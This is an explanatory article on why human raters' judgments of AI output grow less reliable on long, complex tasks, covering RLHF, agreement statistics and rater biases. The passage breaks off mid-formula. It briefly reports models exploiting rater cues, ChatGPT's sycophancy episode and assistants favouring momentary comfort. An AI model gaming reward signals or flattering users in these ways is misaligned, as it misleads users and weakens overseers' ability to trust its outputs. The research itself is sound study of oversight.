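# Why human feedback becomes less reliable as AI tasks grow longer and more complex

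## What is human feedback, and how is its reliability measured?

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is people's judgment of a model's output, which developers use to train or evaluate the model. A person might pick the better of two chatbot answers, score a single answer from 1 to 5, or mark it as acceptable. Developers recruit raters, whom papers often call labelers or annotators, to do this work. Their judgments matter most where a program can't check the output. A program can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, but it has no such test for whether a summary is fair or advice is sensible.

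Human feedback relies on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states as one of the field's core intuitions. This is plausible for a two-line summary, but much less obvious for a fifty-page report, a task on which an AI agent took hundreds of steps, or an answer in a field the rater never studied. Whether human judgment stays reliable on such work is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "reliable" means, because raters can agree with each other and still be wrong.

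### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it at OpenAI to teach models to summarize Reddit posts, and their three steps are still the basic method.

People first compare outputs. A rater reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. The team collected more than 64,000 such comparisons.

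Next, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices. This reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a single score, r. The method models the probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring summary about a 73% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which grows as the rejected summary's score rises relative to the preferred one's.

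In the last step the original model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that it earns higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift, which made the full reward for a summary y of a post x

r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)].

The fraction compares how likely the new and old versions of the model are to write that summary. β sets the weight of the penalty, which keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

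*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to general requests. Raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which according to Lambert also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

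Raters see only a small share of the outputs that training rewards. The reward model scores the rest in their place, so habits that raters share in judging answers can end up in the trained model. Lambert also points out that when raters compare answers, the one they choose is only the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

### Lay raters, experts and users

Lay raters are people who pass a screening test and follow written instructions, usually without special knowledge of the subject. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them as contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, used 16 lay raters, who were each paid $16 an hour and had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly to qualify.

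Harder questions require expert graders. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI companies now contract lawyers, medical doctors and people with PhDs to grade answers. Handshake, one supplier of these contractors, has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from this work. According to Lambert, a single human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent.

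Experts and lay raters can judge the same answers differently. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were probably the easier pairs. The dataset doesn't show which group was right.

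User feedback comes from the people who use the product, and can be a thumbs-up, an approval or an interruption. Users have a large advantage over hired raters because they know what their request meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had to infer this from the prompt alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts which responses will receive a "Love" reaction. Training with this model raised those reactions by 28% in live tests, though more reactions don't necessarily mean better answers. The paper also describes user feedback as sparse, often binary and occasionally adversarial.

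This feedback is also biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in production, found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and give it when the model provides a concrete answer. A model that predicted these ratings therefore favored wordy responses over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give ratings at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the changes that may have contributed.

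### What "harder" can mean

A task can be harder to judge because it is longer, because its parts depend on each other, or because judging it takes expertise. A list of two hundred unrelated facts takes a long time to check, but a patient rater can get through it one fact at a time. In a ten-line mathematical proof, an error in line three can invalidate everything below it, and a rater who checks line eight by itself will miss the problem. A layperson may be unable to judge even a single sentence about a drug dose, however much time they have.

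These difficulties tend to occur together. A legal memo is longer than a summary of a Reddit post, its conclusions depend on its earlier sections, and it takes a lawyer to assess. If a study finds that people judge the memo less well, it can't show which difference was responsible unless it varied them separately. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether models improve when trained on the content of users' follow-up messages. The training helped on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

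### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

Agreement is how often two raters give the same judgment, whether or not it is right. Accuracy is how often a judgment matches an answer known to be right, so measuring it requires an answer key, and most open-ended work doesn't have one. The literature also uses "accuracy" to mean agreement. Stiennon and colleagues assessed "labeler accuracy" by checking whether raters chose the summary that the researchers preferred. Ouyang and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.4% for their reward model, meaning that it predicted that share of the raters' choices.

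Accuracy can also mislead, because it combines false positives, where the rater accepts a wrong output, with false negatives, where the rater rejects a correct one. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and a rater approves all 100 without reading them, the rater is 90% accurate but has accepted all ten wrong answers.

Agreement has a similar weakness, since two people who guess will often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form as

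κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level.

Suppose two raters accept or reject answers and agree on 80% of them. If chance agreement is 50%, as it would be if each tossed a fair coin, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. But if each rater accepts 80% of all answers, they would by chance both accept 64% of answers and both reject 4%. Chance agreement is then 68%, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375.

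Some versions of kappa calculate chance agreement as if each rater flipped a fair coin, while the common version, Cohen's kappa, uses how often each rater chose each category. The same raters can therefore get different kappas, so a value is hard to interpret without its definition. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the judgments fall in one category. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they remember about a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0. The annotators may have been careful and the pairs good, but two people who clicked "accept" out of habit would have left almost the same record.

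### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under strict conditions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Let two raters answer a question with two options, one of them right. Each is right with probability p, and neither rater's mistakes depend on the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 71% then implies accuracy of about 82%, and agreement of 55% implies about 66%, so raters of this kind are right more often than they agree. The calculation assumes that they are right more than half the time, because raters who were wrong 82% of the time would also agree on 71% of questions.

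The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard, and it overestimates accuracy whenever they aren't. If half the questions are trivial and the other half are pure guesswork, raters will agree 75% of the time and be right 75% of the time, but the formula estimates their accuracy at 85%.

Systematic errors, which raters share, do more damage than random errors, which differ from rater to rater. Random errors cancel out over many judgments, but averaging cannot remove systematic ones. For example, two raters who always choose the longer answer agree every time, but they are right only when the longer answer is better. A majority vote among three independent raters who are each right 82% of the time is right about 91% of the time, but voting doesn't help if all three make the same mistakes.

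The formula fails for another reason when raters can choose "tie" as well as "A is better" or "B is better", because two raters can then both be wrong and still disagree. In Jha's dataset, the two experts on each item disagreed 50.1% of the time, and the formula has no solution when agreement is below one half. The results also depend heavily on how ties are handled. Experts and crowd workers named opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 comparisons, depending only on the rule for turning a split group into one verdict.

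Sometimes there is no right answer for p to refer to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often produce a score without holding any preference. In one widely used dataset, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Raters may also interpret the criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree even when each applies their own interpretation faithfully.

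Researchers disagree about how much of human error is random. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", which would mean that errors mostly cancel out across many ratings. But Ghafouri and colleagues found a systematic difference when 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness has no objectively correct score, so this doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, but it does show that inconsistency shifted the average instead of canceling out. Lambert's rule seems safer when one answer is clearly better, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept is the case in many RLHF comparisons.

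### The baseline from short tasks

The early RLHF papers are the usual baseline for longer work. Their raters judged short texts (Stiennon and colleagues capped summaries at 48 tokens, or a few dozen words) and agreed about three-quarters of the time.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired raters with each other, on training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired raters with researchers, on one subset | 77% ± 2 |
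| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, on the same subset | 73% ± 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| *HREF* | Screened annotators, across 11 types of instruction | about 60% to 74% |

If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.46. Expertise in the task did not obviously improve agreement, since the researchers who designed the summarization project agreed with each other no more often than their contractors did. Screening did not obviously help either, since the last group of raters that Ouyang and colleagues hired took no screening test and agreed more often than those who had passed one. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably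 raised their agreement rates.

Their data allow a rough test of whether the errors were random. Under the formula, 72% agreement implies about 83% accuracy. If mistakes were independent, the majority of three raters should then match a researcher about 78% of the time. The team observed a rise from 72% to 77%, which is close to that prediction, but the paper gives no margin of error for the gain, and the test cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also means the judgments are no longer independent, so accuracy cannot be inferred from their agreement.

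Agreement varied considerably even within this one short task. The same researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from a person, and about 65% of the time when both came from a single model trained with RLHF. The summaries in the second comparison were closer in quality, while the length of the texts and the expertise required were much the same. A low agreement rate on long reports could also be due to the reports being close in quality.

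## Why does judging get harder as work gets longer and more complex?

Raters in the early RLHF studies had time to read both summaries in full and look back at the original post. A rater with an hour for a fifty-page report must choose what to check. Lack of time is the most obvious reason judgments get worse on longer work, but several other reasons would remain even if the rater had all week.

### Limited time

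*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on time pressure among patent examiners. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. These examiners became more lenient, which is a systematic error. If raters of AI output react the same way, a lack of time will mostly add false positives, meaning approvals of bad work.

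A simple model shows how quickly partial checking loses its value. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A text has n factual claims, each wrong with probability e. The rater checks m of them and catches a wrong one with probability d. A checked claim therefore produces a catch with probability ed, and

P(the text contains an error) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

P(the rater catches an error) = 1 − (1 − ed)^m.

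Dividing the second by the first gives the share of flawed texts the rater catches. The table uses e = 0.02 and d = 0.8.

| | Short text, fully checked | Long text, partly checked | Long text, fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the text (n) | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Claims checked (m) | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Texts with at least one error | 18% | 98% | 98% |
| Flawed texts that the rater catches | 81% | 28% | 98% |
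| Accepted texts that contain an error | 4% | 98% | 56% |

The rater's approval is informative for the short text, since it lowers the chance of an error from 18% to 4%. It is almost uninformative for the partly checked long text, where the chance falls only from 98.2% to 97.6%. The average long text has four errors, and this rater finds about one error in every three such texts.

The last column shows that raters miss flawed long texts because they leave part of the text unchecked, not because of length alone. A rater who checks all 200 claims catches 98% of flawed texts, a higher rate than for the short text, because a long text has more errors to find.

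In the model, errors are independent and the rater never reports an error that isn't there. Real errors often cluster, for example when one misread source makes ten claims wrong. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer texts, but the affected texts contain more of them.

The assumption about false alarms matters more, because raters can catch more errors just by objecting more readily. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical example in which a reviewer's detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no gain in skill, because the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. False alarms add up over a long text. If a rater wrongly objects to 5% of correct claims and checks 20 claims that are all correct, the chance of at least one objection is 64%. At 20%, it is almost 99%. Raters of long work must therefore either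 reject a great deal of good work or object less readily and miss more errors.

### What a claim-by-claim check leaves out

The model also treats a text as a list of separate claims that the rater can check individually. Real texts are hard to divide this way, and some errors don't belong to any single claim.

Some errors are visible only when a rater compares distant parts of a text. A report might put a company's revenue at $4.2 million on page 3 and calculate its growth from a figure of $2.4 million on page 40, and each sentence looks fine by itself. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the text does. Ten claims form 45 pairs, while 200 claims form 19,900, and a rater who reads only 20 of the 200 can compare fewer than 1% of those pairs. A careful reader can ignore most pairs because they are unrelated, but has to remember the figure on page 3 to notice the conflict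 on page 40. Few studies have directly measured how often raters miss such errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers a hint, as it found that overall preference scores underweight both inconsistency and factual errors.

**Some evidence lies outside the text.** A false citation can look exactly like a real one until somebody looks it up. According to figures Naito cites, about one in twenty papers that passed peer review in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Sometimes even an expert can't get the evidence. Naito also describes a 2020 paper on the drug hydroxychloroquine that relied on data nobody could verify. The World Health Organization paused part of a major trial because of the paper, which was later retracted.

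Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. These are self-reports, and people who check some of the time may still leave most claims unchecked. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically at work. People may also defer to the AI's answer instead of seeking evidence when the subject is unfamiliar.

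**Rare errors.** In the model, lowering the error rate from 2% to 0.2% leaves 33% of long texts flawed. A rater who checks 20 claims catches only about 10% of those flawed texts, down from 28% at the higher error rate, because most now contain a single error that probably lies in the unchecked part. This assumes that the rater stays just as alert, but research on automation that Naito cites suggests that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. If the rater checks only ten claims and has a 50% chance of noticing each error, the share caught falls to 3%.

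More accurate models still help. Even with the relaxed rater, about 32% of all long texts are both flawed and accepted, compared with 71% at the higher error rate. But the rater contributes almost nothing to that improvement.

Some effects of an answer appear only long after a rater has judged it. A database design may work in a demonstration and fail a year later when traffic grows. It may take even longer to find out whether advice to leave a job was good. The rater has to predict these outcomes but can see immediately whether an answer is pleasant to read. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to offer what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

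Delay also keeps raters from learning from their mistakes. In Naito's analysis, reviewing institutions get feedback only from the errors their reviewers detect, so an institution that misses most errors has few signs that anything is wrong. Support for delay as a cause comes more from argument than from measurement, because a study would have to follow the same outputs for months or years.

### Surface cues

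Raters usually have to give a verdict even when their checks haven't settled it. In RLHF the verdict is often a comparison, and the same model can show how often the checks fail to decide one. Suppose a rater compares two 200-claim reports, one with 2% of its claims wrong and the other with 4%. The rater checks 20 claims in each, catches 80% of the wrong ones among them, and prefers the report with fewer errors found.

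The checks then favor the better report 38% of the time and the worse one 16% of the time. The other 46% are ties, usually because the rater found no errors in either report. A rater who breaks ties by flipping a coin is right 61% of the time, compared with about 85% for one who checks every claim. A rater who instead breaks ties by choosing the longer report is right 84% of the time if the better report is longer, but only 38% if the worse one is. Under these numbers, the cue used to break ties affects the rater's accuracy more than the checking does.

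Confidence is one such cue. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* varied the assertiveness and complexity of model outputs and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted their error marking, and they preferred the more assertive outputs. The outputs came from 2023 models, whose errors may have been easier to spot than those of current models.

Length and citations have drawn more attention since then, because many AI products now search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. Users typed their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the better answer. The team fitted the same kind of preference model that RLHF uses, with extra terms for features of the answers. Each coefficient β measures how strongly a feature is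 associated with winning. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that leads by one normalized unit on that feature has a σ(β) chance of winning.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, on simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

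Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. The association was not statistically significant for citations that contradicted the claim. A language model sorted the citations from about 800 conversations into these groups. Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found loosely related sources and claims that differed subtly from what the source said, which a user would be unlikely to notice without opening the page.

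Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have won the votes. Preferring a surface feature is also not always a mistake. A longer answer may cover more, and length had a smaller effect on factual questions, which suggests that users like it mainly where it is useful. Users tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, which may have been sensible. The team suggests that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

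In a more recent analysis, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They studied 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. With other features held constant, including length and the amount of unique content, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's citation lead over its competitor lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A more diverse set of sources raised it by 1.8 points, and length had no significant effect. Annotators with PhDs showed the same preference for fewer but more varied citations in a second set of 169 comparisons. They also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, a flaw that readers have to check for.

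So not everyone prefers long, heavily cited answers. Researchers may be better judges of scientific answers than the general public, and their access to sources may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered. The effects in both studies are also modest, enough to influence a close comparison but not to decide one where one answer is much better.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same content presented as text and as audio, and found that listeners were less sensitive to length than readers. Part of the appeal of a long answer may therefore be how it looks on the page.

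Evidence on formatting is weaker. Miroyan and colleagues also compared one model with and without web search in an ordinary chat setting. When users asked for a text to be processed, they voted somewhat more often for the version without search, which often used lists and headings. The researchers suggest that presentation may have influenced users, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077).

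Any cue that raters reward is also something that a model can learn to exploit in training.

### How raters read

Raters skip parts of even short texts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 300 paid participants read as they compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where the participant pointed the mouse, so the recordings show roughly what each person read and for how long.

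Participants skipped few words at the start of an answer and more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They often seem to have decided partway through. The claim-checking model doesn't account for this, because it treats errors as equally likely everywhere. If a report's errors are mostly in its last sections, a rater who reads from the top and stops early will do worse than the model predicts.

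The study also examined how reading habits related to agreement. A reading path is the sequence of moves a reader makes between the prompt and the two answers, and its length is the number of moves, not the amount of text.

| Reading behavior | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length (moves) | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
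| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |
| Re-reading a section | more common | less common |
| Going back and forth between the answers | less common | more common |

Re-reading was associated with agreement, while long paths and slow reading were associated with disagreement. Re-reading also makes a path longer, but de Langis and colleagues interpret the findings as two kinds of behavior. Raters who re-read mostly returned to the answer they were about to choose, apparently to confirm it, whereas moving repeatedly between the answers was a sign of indecision. The study can't show that re-reading improves judgments, because raters may both quickly confirm their choice and agree when one answer is obviously better. The differences in path length and speed were also small.

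Raters who disagreed had read about as much as raters who agreed, so skipping text did not noticeably reduce agreement. But two raters who both skip the last paragraph will miss any error in it, even if they agree.

All of this happened with short texts. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words in total and never exceeded 825, because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. People may read a long report differently, perhaps more carefully if they are paid to, though they would also have more to skip. Tiredness may matter less than expected. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports no loss of data quality in longer rating sessions, although rating many short items differs from reading one long document.

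### Raters with no settled preference

The explanations so far rest on the assumption that a rater with enough time and information would reach the right verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether there is always a verdict to reach. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

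In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. An operation sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same odds.

Longer work probably leaves more room for this second problem. A report can be thorough, clear, cautious and original to different degrees, and a rater who thinks mainly about coverage one day and clarity another could choose differently each time without misreading anything. This is an inference, since the studies described here didn't test whether the problem grows with length. The problem also occurs in short exchanges, as the erratic scores for an exchange of greetings showed.

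Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process, such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and assigned the categories themselves.

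A second test used pairs of prompts that said the same thing in different words. Raters scored how harmful each prompt was, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Inattention could explain some of these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. A stronger objection is that a reward model can still learn from an unsteady preference, since someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts leans toward A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not where the rater has no preference or where choices vary with irrelevant features such as wording and order.

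The most direct test of reliability is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
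| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people knew what they had wanted from their own queries, so they had an advantage over hired raters. Yet they repeated their choices 68% of the time, while different raters in the early RLHF papers agreed about 73% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and ten participants give only a rough estimate. With 29 pairs, the "slightly better" result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Some participants may also have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

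Judgments with a repeat rate of 68% can still be useful. If each choice independently matches the person's usual preference with a fixed probability, that probability is 80%, and averaging can remove much of the noise. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the reliability of a single rater's scores for text was 0.241, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from the items and none from the raters. Averaging the scores of about nine raters raised the reliability to 0.738, at about nine times the cost.

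### How much length explains by itself

In MultiPref, the dataset that Jha also analyzed, raters agreed only slightly less on longer texts, which suggests that length is not the main reason judging gets harder. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) measured this while studying whether quick decisions indicate strong preferences. For each rater, it calculated the correlation between the length of the texts and the degree of consensus among the four people who judged each pair. The median was −0.07, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in consensus.

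Raters spent more time on longer texts, with a median correlation of 0.47, which means many were at least partly adjusting their effort. Kaufmann and colleagues add that raters may still skim or skip parts of longer texts.

The result suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, at least for texts of this size. The team had removed comparisons that included any text over 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and a willing rater can still read a text of that length from start to finish. In the claim-checking model, too, length does little harm until the rater can no longer check everything. If raters start relying on the same surface cues as texts get longer, they could also keep agreeing just as often while more of their verdicts are wrong.

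## Do raters agree less about long answers and reports?

There is no clear evidence that raters agree less about long answers and reports. Experts who had to choose between two research reports agreed about 71% of the time, close to the roughly 73% for hired raters comparing short texts in the early RLHF studies. Agreement in other studies of long answers ranged from 55% to 84%, and differences in how researchers set up the comparisons could explain much of that range.

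### Paragraph-length answers in 2023 and 2024

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with experts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired one to three freelancers with a relevant degree in each of seven fields and showed them 20 pairs of answers per field. Each pair contained a popular Reddit answer and either a GPT-3 answer or a less popular Reddit answer. The experts picked the better answer and justified their choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

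Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each. If chance agreement was 50%, these values correspond to agreement on 70% to 83% of pairs, about as high as for short texts. History had both the longest answers and the highest agreement. But when two raters judge 20 pairs, a kappa near 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the order of the fields could be due to chance.

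Physicians agreed much less in Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*. Three doctors, all specialists in radiology or pathology, compared answers to four batches of 100 consumer health questions, with two doctors judging each batch. For each quality, such as correctness, they chose answer A, answer B, "tie" (equally good) or "neither" (equally bad). The kappas below are calculated from the paper's figures for observed and chance agreement.

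| Quality | First batch: observed / chance | Kappa | Fourth batch: observed / chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45% / 25% | 0.27 | 49% / 42% | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness | 47% / 27% | 0.27 | 20% / 19% | 0.01 |
| Risk of harm | 51% / 38% | 0.21 | 81% / 82% | −0.06 |
| Efficiency (nothing missing or superfluous) | 32% / 24% | 0.11 | 11% / 11% | 0.00 |

Despite the paper's title, length can't explain these results, because the prompt asked the models for three sentences at most. The "tie" option explains more. Across all four batches, about two-thirds of the disagreements were between a doctor who chose a winner and one who chose a tie, and only 11% were between doctors who chose opposite winners.

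### Research reports

Deep research systems search for sources and write a long, cited report on a user's question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested how consistently experts judge such reports. The five annotators earned $31 an hour on average. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and one was a mathematician who had annotated computer science before.

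The annotators read three reports on the same computer science question, each from a different system. They awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, and could declare ties. A comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. Two annotators ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, and the researchers split every ranking into three pairs, which gave 600 pairs. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of them. With three possible verdicts, agreement by chance would be about one-third, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3.

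The agreement rate here also depends heavily on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when one annotator declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They say that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit would raise it to only 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit would fit the published number. In that case, the annotators chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and one declared a tie while the other picked a winner in about 28%.

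Annotators also seem to agree more when the systems differ more in quality. Agreement was 55.3% on pairs from the two systems that the experts ranked highest, and 73.1% on pairs from the best and worst systems. Both comparisons used the same annotators, instructions and tie rule. But if the team sampled its six systems evenly, each figure comes from only about 40 pairs and has a margin of error of around 15 points.

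A much larger study produced a higher figure. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts per pair and no option to declare a tie. The researchers told the experts to read both reports in full and suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. They deliberately made the pairs difficult by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

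In the study by Lv and colleagues, any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three agreed on 57.8%, compared with 25% by chance. The professionals who graded work products for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark agreed at almost the same rate, about 71%. Lv and colleagues' figure may be slightly high, since they reviewed batches with low agreement and had pairs judged again when a rater reported low confidence.

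Much of the gap between 55.0% and 71.4% could come from the tie option. If the Allen Institute's annotators had flipped a coin each time they would have chosen a tie, they would have agreed on at most 69% of pairs, assuming that full credit explains the 82.9%.

Lv and colleagues describe 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these preferences. A model could exceed it, because a model can predict the majority's choice better than one rater predicts another's. If raters were independent and all pairs were equally hard, a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority of three raters about 92% of the time. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the true ceiling is probably below 92%, but it could still be above 71.4%.

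### Why the published figures don't form a curve

Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from four other benchmarks of long, researched answers: OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym.

| Benchmark or study | Systems compared | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 6 | 55.0% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% |
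| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa of 0.87 |

These results can't show whether agreement falls as answers get longer, because the studies differ in too many other ways. The Allen Institute used real questions from computer scientists, while ResearchQA used model-generated questions across many fields. The raters had different backgrounds and training. Some teams compared systems of similar quality and others probably didn't. How similar the systems were may alone have moved agreement by 18 points at the Allen Institute. The studies also treat ties differently and report different statistics. For example, if chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.87 would mean about 94% raw agreement.

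Some published figures are also hard to check. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report 69.8% agreement between human raters in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, a benchmark of reports that use both text and images. In a revised version, they explain that only the aggregate results survive, so they can't reconstruct the number of pairs, the individual votes, the handling of ties or the calculation behind the 69.8%.

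They therefore ran a small new test in which two raters from outside the team judged 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. The raters chose the same label (A, B or tie) for 13 pairs (65%), a kappa of 0.466. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

Other benchmarks don't measure agreement between people. In *CompareDR* (2026), one reviewer judged all 80 report pairs, so the "human agreement" scores show how often an automated judge matched that reviewer's choices. Another reviewer might have chosen differently.

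### Judging systems instead of single reports

Developers often want to know which system is better overall, and unreliable judgments can still answer that question if there are enough of them. Suppose raters prefer system A's report to system B's with probability p, independently on each question. With an odd number of comparisons n, the probability that A wins the majority is

P(A wins) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

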